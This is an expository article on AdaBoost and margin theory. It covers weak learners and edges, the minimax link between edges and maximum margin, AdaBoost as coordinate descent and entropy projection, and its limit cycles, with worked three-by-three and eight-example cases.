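# Boosting, margin maximisation and the implicit bias of linear classifiers toward maximum-margin solutions

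## What are boosting, margins and maximum-margin classifiers?

Boosting combines many poor classifiers into one accurate one. A classifier here is a rule that sorts objects into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Each poor classifier votes for a class, with more reliable classifiers given more weight, and the boosted classifier chooses the class with the larger total weight.

Boosting goes back to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who asked in the late 1980s whether a learning procedure only slightly better than guessing can be used to build one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved that it can. Yoav Freund and Schapire later devised AdaBoost, the first practical boosting algorithm, and won the Gödel Prize for it in 2003. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, gives this history and adds that newer boosting systems such as XGBoost, LightGBM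 and CatBoost are now used for tabular data.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) explains boosting with the example of a gambler who wants a program to predict horse races. An expert cannot write down everything that goes into a good bet, but when shown a particular set of races, the expert can offer a rule of thumb that is a little better than chance, such as betting on the horse that has won the most races recently. The gambler then has to decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the rules. AdaBoost solves the first problem by weighting the training examples and the second by weighting the rules.

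### Weak learners and the edge

A training set consists of m examples, each with a description xᵢ and a label yᵢ that is +1 or −1. A weak classifier h assigns +1 or −1 to every description, so the product yᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 when h is right and −1 when it is wrong. Boosting gives each example a weight dᵢ of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1.

The weighted error ε of h is the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong. Its edge r is the weighted correlation of h with the labels:

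r = Σᵢ dᵢ yᵢ h(xᵢ) = (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

Guessing has edge 0 on average, and a perfect classifier has edge 1. The advantage a is one half minus the weighted error, so it is half the edge. A classifier with a weighted error of 40% has an edge of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.1. Høgsgaard writes γ for the advantage, though other papers use γ for a margin, and Mohri calls the advantage the "edge" in *Foundations of Machine Learning*. A reader has to double the values in both sources before comparing them with r.

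A weak learner is a procedure that, for any weighting of the training examples, returns a classifier somewhat better than guessing. Doing this for every weighting is a strong requirement. A common weak classifier is the decision stump, which compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether a person is taller than 1.8 metres. Mohri points out that stumps can fail the requirement. For example, if the four corners of a square centred on the origin are labelled +1 when their two coordinates have opposite signs and −1 otherwise, then under equal weights every stump classifies exactly half of the corners correctly, so its edge over guessing is 0.

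### The AdaBoost algorithm

AdaBoost starts from equal weights, dᵢ = 1/m, and then repeats three steps.

1. Pass the weighted examples to the weak learner, which returns a classifier h with edge r.
2. Give h the coefficient α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
3. Multiply each weight dᵢ by exp(−α yᵢh(xᵢ)), then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

The final classifier is the sign of the sum of the terms αh(x) from all rounds. The coefficient α is 0 for a weak classifier with edge 0 and grows without limit as the edge approaches 1. Because each coefficient depends only on the edge of that round's h, the algorithm can run without advance knowledge of how good the weak classifiers will be. Freund and Schapire stress this as the difference from earlier boosting algorithms.

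*The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) derives a simpler form of the third step and uses it throughout. The new weight of example i is dᵢ/(1 + r) if h classifies it correctly and dᵢ/(1 − r) if not. Before the update, the examples that h classifies correctly hold a share (1 + r)/2 of the weight and the others hold (1 − r)/2, so the divisions bring both shares to one half. Under the new weights, h therefore has edge 0, and the weak learner must return a different classifier in the next round.

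The weak learner may return any classifier with a good enough edge, or it may search the whole collection and return the one with the largest edge. Rudin and colleagues call the second version "optimal" AdaBoost, and *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) calls it "exhaustive".

### A three-by-three example

The only information AdaBoost uses about the training examples is which weak classifiers are right on which examples. Rudin and colleagues record this in a matrix M, with a row for each training example and a column for each weak classifier. The entry Mᵢⱼ is yᵢhⱼ(xᵢ), so it is +1 if hⱼ classifies example i correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The edge of classifier hⱼ is the weighted sum of the entries in column j.

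The simplest non-trivial case has three examples and three weak classifiers, each wrong on a different example:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Example 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Example 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

With equal weights of 1/3, every column sums to −1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3, so all three classifiers have edge 1/3 (error 1/3, advantage 1/6). If the weak learner returns h₁, its coefficient is ½ ln((4/3)/(2/3)) = ½ ln 2, or about 0.347. The weight of example 1, which h₁ gets wrong, rises to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the other two weights fall to (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4 each. Under the new weights, the edge of h₁ is 0, as it always is for the classifier just added, and the edges of h₂ and h₃ have risen to 1/2.

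No single classifier in the table gets all three examples right, but an equal vote of the three classifiers does, by two votes to one on each example.

### Margins

The margin measures how strongly a vote favours the correct label. Let wⱼ be the total coefficient of hⱼ over all rounds, and let the score of x be Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(x). Let zᵢ be the label of the i-th example times its score. This equals Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ, a weighted sum along row i of the matrix, and it is positive exactly when the vote is correct.

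The size of zᵢ means little by itself, because multiplying every coefficient by ten multiplies every zᵢ by ten and changes no prediction. In the three-by-three example, the coefficients (1, 1, 1) give z = 1 on every example. The coefficients (30, 20, 20) give 10, 30 and 30, but these values are larger only because the coefficients are larger. Dividing zᵢ by a norm of w, which measures the vector's overall size, removes this effect. Boosting usually uses the l1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so the normalised margin of example i is zᵢ/‖w‖₁.

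This number lies between −1 and 1. A margin of 1 means that all the classifiers in the vote are correct, −1 that they are all wrong, and 0 that the weighted vote is split evenly (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*). The minimum margin of w is the smallest normalised margin over the training set, and the examples that attain it are the support vectors. The minimum margin is 1/3 for (1, 1, 1) and 10/70, or 1/7, for (30, 20, 20).

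The maximum margin γ is the largest minimum margin that any weight vector achieves. In the example γ = 1/3, so the equal vote is the best possible. This is because each column of M sums to 1, so the three values of z add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is at most ‖w‖₁. The three margins therefore add up to at most 1, and the smallest cannot exceed 1/3.

Training data are separable if some weight vector classifies every example correctly, that is, if γ > 0. The three-by-three data are separable, but the four corners of the square are not if stumps are the only weak classifiers.

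### The other margin: support vector machines

The support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik developed with several colleagues in the 1990s, is also based on margins. It takes a vector of features x, predicts the sign of w·x, and chooses w to maximise the minimum margin, where each margin is divided by the l2 norm ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w. A boosted vote has the same form when its features are the outputs h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, so the two methods differ in the norm and in how they search for w.

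Which classifier has the largest margin can depend on the norm used to measure distance. Suppose one example with label +1 is at (2, 1) in the plane, another with label −1 is at (−2, −1), and a straight line through the origin separates them. The l2 margin is the Euclidean distance from either point to the line, which is the radius of a disc centred at the point that just touches the line. This margin is largest when the line is perpendicular to the segment joining the two points. The weight vector is then proportional to (2, 1), and the l2 margin is √5, about 2.24.

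For the l1 margin, grow squares with upright sides instead. Half the side of the square at the moment of contact is the l1 margin, since dividing by the l1 norm measures distance by the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The best line is now the vertical axis, with weight vector (1, 0) and an l1 margin of 2. The slanted line reaches only 5/3 on this measure. So the l1 norm has put all the weight on the first feature, where the l2 norm spread it over both. (In the three-by-three example both norms favour equal weights, because of its symmetry.)

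Schapire, Freund and colleagues suggest in *Boosting the Margin* (1998) that the l1 margin suits problems where all features have a similar range, as the ±1 outputs of weak classifiers do. They suggest that the l2 margin suits problems where the feature vectors have small Euclidean length.

### Losses that never reach zero

Neither margin appears in what AdaBoost or ordinary gradient descent computes. These methods lower a training loss, a sum over the training examples of a penalty that shrinks as z grows. Two penalties matter most here:

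- the exponential loss, exp(−z);
- the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−z)), the standard choice in logistic regression.

The exponential and logistic losses are almost equal for confident correct answers (both are about 0.0067 at z = 5), but the exponential loss is much larger for confident mistakes. At z = −5, it is about 148, while the logistic loss is about 5.

AdaBoost reduces the exponential loss by coordinate descent, changing one coefficient at a time. The weight dᵢ is example i's share of the total loss, and α is the change in the chosen coefficient that lowers the total the most. In the first round of the three-by-three example, the total falls from 3 to 2√2, about 2.83. Example 1 accounts for √2 of the new total, so its new weight is 1/2.

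On separable data neither loss has a minimiser. If w classifies everything correctly, every zᵢ is positive, so doubling w lowers every penalty. Scaling w up further brings the total towards zero, but no finite w reaches it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, if the step size is small enough, the length of w grows without limit. Let w* be any vector that separates the data. At every finite w, a small move along w* raises every zᵢ, which lowers the loss, so the slope of the loss is never zero. But gradient descent drives the slope towards zero, which can happen only if every zᵢ, and with it the length of w, grows without limit. Only the direction of w, which is w divided by its norm, can converge.

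The loss is also a poor guide to which direction that will be, as four weight vectors for the three-by-three example show:

| Coefficients | Values of z | Minimum margin | Total exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 1, 3, 3 | 1/7 | 0.47 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 10, 10, 10 | 1/3 | 0.00014 |
| (30, 20, 20) | 10, 30, 30 | 1/7 | 0.00005 |

The last row has the lowest loss but less than half the best margin. Rudin and colleagues make the general point that the exponential loss can be brought arbitrarily close to zero along any separating direction, however small its margin. So if AdaBoost ends up with large margins, the cause must be how it reduces the loss.

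### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to pick one particular solution among many that fit the data, although nothing in the loss singles that solution out. The word "bias" here doesn't imply unfairness or error. In explicit regularisation, by contrast, the designer favours some solutions by adding a penalty to the loss, for example on the length of w. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that when a linear classifier has more features than training examples, infinitely many directions may label the training data correctly, and training arrives at one of them, though only some predict well on new data.

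When a linear classifier is trained on separable data, the implicit bias concerns the limiting direction of w, which depends on the optimisation method as much as on the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the l2 maximum-margin direction. Coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which is AdaBoost, tends towards large l1 margins instead.

The choice of direction bears on an old puzzle about boosting. A voting classifier is the sign of a weighted average of classifiers from a base class. The traditional measure of a class's flexibility, and so of how easily it can fit noise, is its VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Stumps on a single feature have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points on a line in all four ways but cannot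 label three points plus, minus, plus. For votes over T classifiers, the bound on the VC dimension that Mohri quotes from Freund and Schapire grows slightly faster than T, which suggests that a long run of boosting should eventually do worse on new data.

Schapire and colleagues reported in 1998 that boosting often kept improving accuracy on new data after the training error had reached zero. Extra rounds could no longer correct any mistakes on the training set, but they could still raise the margins.

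## Why does the weak learner's edge set the largest possible margin?

How far boosting can raise the margins depends on the weak classifiers through a single number. Under any weighting d of the training examples, some weak classifier has the largest edge. If d is chosen to make this best edge as small as possible, the best edge that remains is exactly the maximum margin γ:

γ = max over w of minᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ = min over d of maxⱼ Σᵢ dᵢMᵢⱼ.

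On the left, w ranges over votes with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1, so each sum is a normalised margin. On the right, d ranges over weightings of the examples, and each sum is an edge. The identity assumes that for every classifier h, the collection also contains its opposite, −h. A negative coefficient on h can then be written as a positive coefficient on −h, and the best edge is never below 0.

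### Proof

One half of the identity takes a line. A weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers averaged, so for any vote w and any weighting d,

minᵢ (margin of example i) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢMᵢⱼwⱼ ≤ maxⱼ (edge of hⱼ).

The double sum in the middle is both the average margin, with the examples weighted by d, and the average edge, with the classifiers weighted by w. So for any weighting of the examples, no vote can have a minimum margin above the best classifier's edge.

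The other half says that some vote has a minimum margin of at least v, where v is the smallest best edge over all weightings. Suppose instead that every vote has a minimum margin below v. Each vote corresponds to a point in m-dimensional space whose coordinates are its margins on the m examples. These points form a closed, bounded, convex set C. Let K be the set of points whose coordinates are all at least v. By assumption C and K do not meet, so a hyperplane separates them, and there is a vector d such that d·z < d·u for every z in C and every u in K.

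No entry of d can be negative, because K extends upwards without limit in every coordinate and a negative entry would make d·u unbounded below. Dividing d by the sum of its entries therefore gives a weighting of the examples. After this rescaling, the smallest value of d·u on K is v, so every vote has an average margin below v under d. A vote can consist of a single classifier, and its average margin is then that classifier's edge. Every edge is therefore below v under d, which contradicts the choice of v.

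### A game and two linear programmes

The identity is a case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the first player picks a training example and the second picks a weak classifier. The second player wins a point if the classifier labels the example correctly and loses a point otherwise, so M is the payoff matrix. Both players may choose at random. The first player's probabilities are then a weighting d, the second player's are a vote w, and the double sum above is the second player's average payoff.

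In the three-by-three example, a classifier-picker who always plays h₁ loses every time to an opponent who plays example 1. Playing the three classifiers with equal probability wins 1/3 of a point on average, whichever example the opponent picks. The example-picker can limit the loss to 1/3 by also playing the three examples with equal probability, since every classifier then has edge 1/3. (The opposite classifiers have edge −1/3, so they do not raise the best edge.) Both sides of the identity therefore equal 1/3, and both strategies are optimal because no margin can exceed a best edge.

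Other strategies give looser bounds. The coefficients (30, 20, 20) guarantee a margin of only 1/7, while the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) that AdaBoost reaches after one round allow an edge of 1/2. Together, these show only that γ lies between 1/7 and 1/2.

Each player's problem is also a linear programme, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints:

- maximise ρ over votes w, subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ ρ for every example i;
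- minimise v over weightings d, subject to Σᵢ dᵢMᵢⱼ ≤ v for every classifier j.

The two programmes are duals, with one variable in each for every constraint in the other, so they have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming. At the optimum, both inequalities in the first half of the proof become equalities. An example can then carry weight only if its margin is exactly γ, which makes it a support vector, and a classifier can have a positive coefficient only if its edge is exactly γ. Suppose the three-by-three table gains a fourth example that h₁, h₂ and h₃ all classify correctly. The equal vote has margin 1 on this example, which is greater than γ, so the optimal weighting gives the example no weight.

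### Weak learnability and separability are the same condition

A sample is weakly learnable if, for every weighting, some classifier has a positive edge. By the identity, this means γ > 0, which is also the condition for separability. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010) state in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* that the guaranteed edge equals the l1 margin. They credit Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, with first using von Neumann's theorem to connect weak learnability and separability, and Rätsch and Warmuth (2005), in *Efficient Margin Maximizing with Boosting*, with the exact correspondence. If a weak learner has advantage a under every weighting, the maximum margin is at least 2a.

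The identity also explains why no vote of stumps can separate the four corners of the square, since every stump has edge 0 when the corners are weighted equally.

*Weak Learnability = Linear Separability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2008) gives a geometric picture in which each row of M is a point with one coordinate per classifier. Averaging the rows with weights d gives each classifier's edge under d, so weak learnability means that no weighted average of the rows is the origin. Separability means that some plane through the origin has all the rows strictly on one side.

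Both conditions concern only the sample. Telgarsky (2011) points out in *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* that the usual weak-learning assumption is stronger than the identity requires, because it covers every distribution over possible inputs.

The equivalence also shows that a single pair of contradictory examples can break the weak-learning assumption. Suppose a large sample is separable with a wide margin, except that one input appears twice with opposite labels. Every classifier is right on one copy and wrong on the other, so putting half the weight on each copy gives every classifier an edge of 0. Therefore γ = 0 for the whole sample.

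Shalev-Shwartz and Singer rule out such weightings by capping each weight at 1/k. Against a given vote, the most damaging weighting then spreads its weight evenly over the k examples with the smallest margins. The identity changes accordingly. The best classifier's edge, minimised over capped weightings, equals the largest average of the k smallest margins that any vote can achieve. With k = 1 this is the original identity. With k = m only equal weights are allowed, and the best vote is the best single classifier. If k is a tenth of the sample and both sides of the identity equal a positive value ρ, some vote has a margin of at least ρ on 90% of the examples.

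### AdaBoost as coordinate descent

The identity guarantees AdaBoost an edge of at least γ in every round, whatever the example weights, provided the weak learner returns the best classifier. The exponential loss L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ), where zᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ as before, determines how AdaBoost uses that edge.

AdaBoost's example weights are the normalised gradient of the loss L, without the minus sign. The derivative of L with respect to zᵢ is −exp(−zᵢ). Dropping the minus sign and dividing by the total gives exp(−zᵢ)/L, which equals AdaBoost's weight dᵢ because the two start at the same value and follow the same update. Both are 1/m when w = 0. Adding α to the coefficient of hⱼ raises zᵢ by αMᵢⱼ, which multiplies exp(−zᵢ) by exp(−αMᵢⱼ), as in AdaBoost's third step.

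The derivative with respect to a coefficient wⱼ is

∂L/∂wⱼ = −Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ exp(−zᵢ) = −L × (edge of hⱼ under d).

So the classifier with the largest edge is the coordinate along which the loss falls fastest, and a weak learner that returns it makes AdaBoost a greedy coordinate descent. (It is also steepest descent in the l1 norm, one of a family of methods with different implicit biases.)

It remains to choose how far to move. If hⱼ has edge r, the examples that it gets right hold a share (1 + r)/2 of the loss, and the others hold (1 − r)/2. Adding α to its coefficient multiplies the loss by

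Z(α) = ½(1 + r)exp(−α) + ½(1 − r)exp(α).

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(2α) = (1 + r)/(1 − r), or α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This is AdaBoost's coefficient, so AdaBoost performs an exact line search, minimising the loss along the chosen coordinate. This step multiplies the loss by √(1 − r²). With r = 1/3, the loss falls from 3 to 2√2, as in the first round of the three-by-three example.

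### AdaBoost as a series of projections

As noted earlier, the new weights always give the classifier just added an edge of 0. Many other weightings would do the same, and Kivinen and Warmuth showed in *Boosting as Entropy Projection* that AdaBoost picks the one closest to the old weights. They measure closeness by the relative entropy of the new weights d′ from the old weights d, Σᵢ d′ᵢ ln(d′ᵢ/dᵢ), which is zero when the two weightings agree and positive otherwise.

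To find the closest weighting, minimise the relative entropy subject to two constraints: the new edge of hⱼ is 0 and the new weights add up to 1. With Lagrange multipliers α and μ for the constraints, setting the derivative with respect to d′ᵢ to zero gives

ln(d′ᵢ/dᵢ) + 1 + αMᵢⱼ + μ = 0,

so d′ᵢ is proportional to dᵢ exp(−αMᵢⱼ). The exponential update comes from the choice of relative entropy as the distance, and the coefficient of hⱼ in the vote is the multiplier for the demand that hⱼ become useless. For classifiers that output only ±1 the projection is exact. If they output intermediate values to express confidence, AdaBoost's formula for α gives only an approximate projection.

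The distance moved, measured by relative entropy, is −ln Z(α), which is also the fall in the logarithm of the loss. In the three-by-three example, the first round moves the weights from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), a distance of ½ ln(9/8), or about 0.059. The weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) would also make h₁ no better than chance, but they are 0.405 away.

Each projection sets one classifier's edge to 0 but may make the edges of earlier classifiers nonzero again. If the second round adds h₂, the weights become (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and h₁ has edge 1/3 again. The projections can never make all three edges 0 at once, because each row of the table sums to 1 and so the three edges always add up to 1. For any separable sample, the edges likewise cannot all be 0, because a weighting with every edge at 0 would make γ = 0.

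This gap matters for proofs of convergence. Relative entropy obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If d* is any weighting under which hⱼ has edge 0, the distance from d* to the old weights equals the distance from d* to the new weights plus the distance moved. If some d* gave every classifier edge 0, each round would bring the weights closer to it. No such d* exists on separable data, so the argument does not apply there.

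### Why the dual problem has a solution when the loss has none

Collins, Schapire and Singer, in *Logistic Regression, AdaBoost and Bregman Distances*, fill the gap by dropping the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Let qᵢ = exp(−zᵢ) be the unnormalised weight of example i, and measure distance by the unnormalised relative entropy, Σᵢ (pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + qᵢ − pᵢ). The zero vector is now an allowed weighting, and it makes every classifier useless. Its distance to q is Σᵢ qᵢ, which is the exponential loss. AdaBoost's steps are still projections, and reducing the loss moves the weights closer to zero.

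The dual problem is to minimise Σᵢ (qᵢ ln qᵢ − qᵢ + 1), with 0 ln 0 taken as 0, over all vectors q with no negative entries and Σᵢ qᵢMᵢⱼ = 0 for every j. This sum measures how far q is from AdaBoost's starting point (1, …, 1). The permitted set is closed and contains the zero vector. Because the sum is continuous and grows without limit as q grows, it has a minimum on this set. Only one q attains it, because the sum is strictly convex.

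The choice of w is not confined to a bounded region. On separable data, the loss keeps falling as w grows without bound, while the weights exp(−zᵢ) shrink to zero, which is an ordinary point of the dual problem. Zero is also the only permitted point, since any other could be divided by its sum to give a weighting with every edge at 0, which separability rules out. If the data instead consist of the same description twice, once with each label, the dual solution is q = (1, 1), and the loss has a minimum of 2 at w = 0. Telgarsky proves that the dual solution exists and is unique for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, and that it puts positive weight on exactly the examples in the hard core.

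Collins and colleagues used this dual problem to give the first proof that AdaBoost always drives the exponential loss to its infimum, assuming that the weak learner returns the best classifier. When the infimum is zero, the theorem shows only that the unnormalised weights tend to zero. It doesn't establish what happens to the normalised weights d or the direction of w.

### The existence of a large margin does not find it

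The minimax identity shows that a vote with margin γ exists, but its proof by separating hyperplane gives no way to build one, so the identity doesn't determine the direction of w either. *Lecture 13* (Zhang and Sullivant, 2021) calls this route from weak learnability to separability "nonconstructive". A linear-programming solver could find the best vote if the matrix were small enough to write out, but in boosting it is often far too large.

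AdaBoost's line search minimises the loss along one coordinate, which may not be the best step for the margin. In the three-by-three example, suppose the first three rounds add h₁, h₂ and h₃ in turn. Their edges are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which give coefficients of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. The vote classifies every example correctly, but its minimum margin is only 0.05, whereas equal coefficients would give 1/3. Later rounds even out the coefficients here, but on some other matrices AdaBoost never reaches a margin of γ.

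Robert Freund (not Yoav Freund), Grigas and Mazumder (2013), in *AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods*, trace such failures to the coefficients alone. They show that AdaBoost chooses classifiers and reweights examples by mirror descent, a standard method, to find the example weighting that minimises the best classifier's edge. The votes it builds are candidate solutions to the maximum-margin problem, and their margins approach γ when the coefficients, which act as step sizes, are suitably chosen.

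## How large a margin does AdaBoost reach, and do its weights settle into a cycle?

AdaBoost's line search does not take the margin into account, but on separable data the minimum margin eventually exceeds any value below γ/2, where γ is the maximum margin. Whether it reaches γ depends on how the example weights change from round to round.

### The half-margin guarantee

Suppose AdaBoost has run for T rounds with edges r₁, …, r_T and coefficients α₁, …, α_T, and let A be the sum of the coefficients. A equals ‖w‖₁ unless AdaBoost has used both a classifier and its opposite. In that case ‖w‖₁ is smaller, which only makes the positive margins larger.

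If example i has a margin of at most θ, for some θ ≥ 0, then zᵢ ≤ θA, so exp(θA − zᵢ) is at least 1. For every other example this exponential is still positive. The share of examples with margin at most θ therefore cannot exceed the average of the exponentials:

share ≤ exp(θA) × (1/m) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ).

Each round multiplies the exponential loss by √(1 − r²), and exp(θα) equals ((1 + r)/(1 − r)) to the power θ/2. Combining the two gives

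share ≤ Πₜ √((1 − rₜ)^(1−θ) (1 + rₜ)^(1+θ)).

With θ = 0 this is a bound on the training error. For larger θ, taking logarithms shows that a factor is below 1 exactly when θ is below Y(rₜ), where

Y(r) = −ln(1 − r²) / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Y increases with r. If every edge is at least r and θ < Y(r), each round multiplies the bound by at most the factor for r, which is below 1, so the bound shrinks geometrically. Once it falls below 1/m, no example can have a margin of θ or less. For example, if every edge is at least 1/3 and θ = 0.1, each round multiplies the bound by at most 0.976, and 286 rounds are enough to give all 1,000 examples in a training set a margin above 0.1.

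A power series shows how Y compares with r:

Y(r) = (r/2) × (1 + r²/2 + r⁴/3 + …) / (1 + r²/3 + r⁴/5 + …).

Every term in the numerator is at least as large as the matching term in the denominator, so Y(r) ≥ r/2. Y(r) is almost equal to r/2 for small edges, with Y(0.1) = 0.050, and exceeds it by more for large ones, with Y(0.5) = 0.262 and Y(0.9) = 0.564. It stays below r for every edge.

If the weak learner returns the best classifier in every round, the minimax identity guarantees that every edge is at least γ. AdaBoost's minimum margin therefore eventually exceeds any number below Y(γ), which is at least γ/2. For a weak learner with advantage a, the edges are at least 2a, so the margin guaranteed in the limit is at least a. *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2007) credits the bound γ/2 to Schapire, Freund and colleagues and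 the sharper Y(γ) to Rätsch and Warmuth.

### Example weights as a dynamical system

The guarantee uses only a lower limit on the edges. To find the margin that AdaBoost actually reaches, one needs the edges themselves, which depend on the example weights. In 2004 Rudin and colleagues therefore studied AdaBoost as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next. The state is the weighting d. The rule is the simplified weight update from before, which divides each dᵢ by 1 + rMᵢⱼ, where hⱼ is the classifier with the largest edge, r. This rule does not use the coefficients of the vote, so one can follow the weights alone and work out the vote afterwards.

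On separable data, the weights never converge to fixed values, because every edge is at least γ > 0 and so each update changes every positive weight. The simplest possible long-run behaviour is therefore a cycle, in which the same weightings recur in the same order.

### The three-step cycle

The three-by-three case, where each classifier hⱼ is wrong only on example j, can be solved completely. The edge of hⱼ is 1 − 2dⱼ, where dⱼ is the weight on example j. Just after AdaBoost adds hⱼ to the vote, the edge of hⱼ is 0, so example j has weight 1/2 and the other two examples share the remaining half.

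Let x be the smallest weight. The classifier that is wrong on this lightest example has the largest edge, r = 1 − 2x, and joins the vote next. The update raises the weight x to 1/2 and divides the other two weights, 1/2 and r/2, by 1 + r. The new smallest weight is r/(2(1 + r)), so the next edge is

1 − r/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + r).

The second round has edge 1/2, as computed earlier. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on, the ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers. They converge to the solution of r = 1/(1 + r), which is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Near this limit each round removes about 62% of the remaining distance. The smallest weight converges to (1 − r)/2 = (3 − √5)/4, about 0.191, and the weights approach this cycle:

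| Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Next classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.191 | 0.309 | 0.500 | h₁ |
| 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.309 | h₂ |
| 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.191 | h₃ |

In a second cycle, AdaBoost chooses the classifiers in the order h₁, h₃, h₂. When it starts from equal weights, how it breaks ties in the first two rounds determines which cycle it enters.

In either cycle, every classifier receives the same coefficient, about 0.722, once every three rounds. The vote therefore tends towards equal coefficients, and the minimum margin rises from 0.05 after three rounds to 0.21 after six and 0.31 after thirty, converging to the maximum margin of 1/3.

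Y takes the same value at the limiting edge. Since r² = 1 − r, it follows that 1 − r² = r, 1 + r = 1/r and 1 − r = r². The ratio (1 + r)/(1 − r) is then r⁻³, so

Y(0.618…) = −ln r / (−3 ln r) = 1/3.

The general guarantee for this example promised only Y(1/3), about 0.170. AdaBoost does better because its edges stay well above γ.

The formula 1/(1 + r) also generates continued fractions, which have the form 1/(1 + 1/(1 + …)). *Limit Cycles of AdaBoost* (Snedeker, 2022) extends the connection to data on which AdaBoost never misclassifies the same example in two successive rounds. Under that condition, the next edge is 1 − 2S/(1 + r), where S is the current weight of the examples that the next classifier misclassifies. If S = r/2, the next edge is again 1/(1 + r). Snedeker reports the 0.618 cycle on *Iris*, a standard data set of flower measurements, and suspects, but does not prove, that the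 condition governs most cycles.

### An example where AdaBoost falls short

AdaBoost maximises the margin in the three-by-three example, but it does not always do so, even when the weak learner returns the best classifier. Rudin and colleagues showed this with a counterexample that has eight examples and eight classifiers. For each classifier, the table lists the examples it gets wrong and its coefficient in a vote with the maximum margin.

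| Classifier | Wrong on examples | Coefficient in the best vote |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 2 | 2/16 |
| h₂ | 3, 4, 5 | 3/16 |
| h₃ | 6, 7 | 4/16 |
| h₄ | 2, 5 | 1/16 |
| h₅ | 2, 4, 8 | 2/16 |
| h₆ | 1, 3, 8 | 2/16 |
| h₇ | 1, 7 | 1/16 |
| h₈ | 5, 6, 8 | 1/16 |

For every example, the coefficients of the classifiers that get it wrong add up to 5/16 (2/16 + 2/16 + 1/16 for Example 1). The coefficients of the classifiers that get it right add up to 11/16, so all eight margins are 11/16 − 5/16 = 3/8.

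No vote can achieve a larger margin. If the examples have weights 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1, each divided by 16, then every classifier has a weighted error of 5/16 and an edge of 3/8, so γ = 3/8 by the minimax identity.

In the first round, four classifiers tie with edge 1/2. If AdaBoost picks h₁, it adds h₃ (edge 2/3) and h₂ (edge 0.7) in the next two rounds, then repeats these three classifiers forever. h₁ misclassifies examples 1 and 2, h₃ misclassifies 6 and 7, and h₂ misclassifies 3, 4 and 5. Each of these groups of examples behaves like a single example in the three-by-three case. All three classifiers are right on example 8, so its weight shrinks to zero. The edges converge to 0.618 and the minimum margin to 1/3, below the achievable 3/8.

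The other five classifiers never get in. The closest is h₈, whose edge reaches 0.603 at one point of the cycle, when h₃ has 0.618. Without these classifiers AdaBoost is stuck, since no vote over h₁, h₂ and h₃ alone has a minimum margin above 1/3. (Some other starting weights do lead to a cycle with the maximum margin, and a variant of AdaBoost with smaller steps reaches 3/8 from equal weights.)

### How the edges determine the margin

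In both examples, the limiting margin equals the function Y evaluated at the limiting edge. This is a case of a general relation between margins and edges, which follows from the formula for the weights.

Since dᵢ = exp(−zᵢ)/L, where L is the exponential loss, each zᵢ equals −ln L − ln dᵢ. The example with the smallest margin has the largest weight. That weight lies between 1/m and 1, so the smallest zᵢ lies between −ln L and −ln L + ln m.

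The loss after T rounds is m times the product of the factors √(1 − rₜ²). The coefficient αₜ is half the denominator of Y(rₜ), so −ln √(1 − rₜ²) = αₜY(rₜ). Substituting this and dividing by A gives

(Σₜ αₜY(rₜ))/A − (ln m)/A ≤ minimum margin ≤ (Σₜ αₜY(rₜ))/A.

As before, A replaces ‖w‖₁ if AdaBoost has used both a classifier and its opposite. On separable data, A grows without limit, so the term (ln m)/A tends to zero. In the long run, the minimum margin is the average of Y over the rounds' edges, weighted by each round's coefficient.

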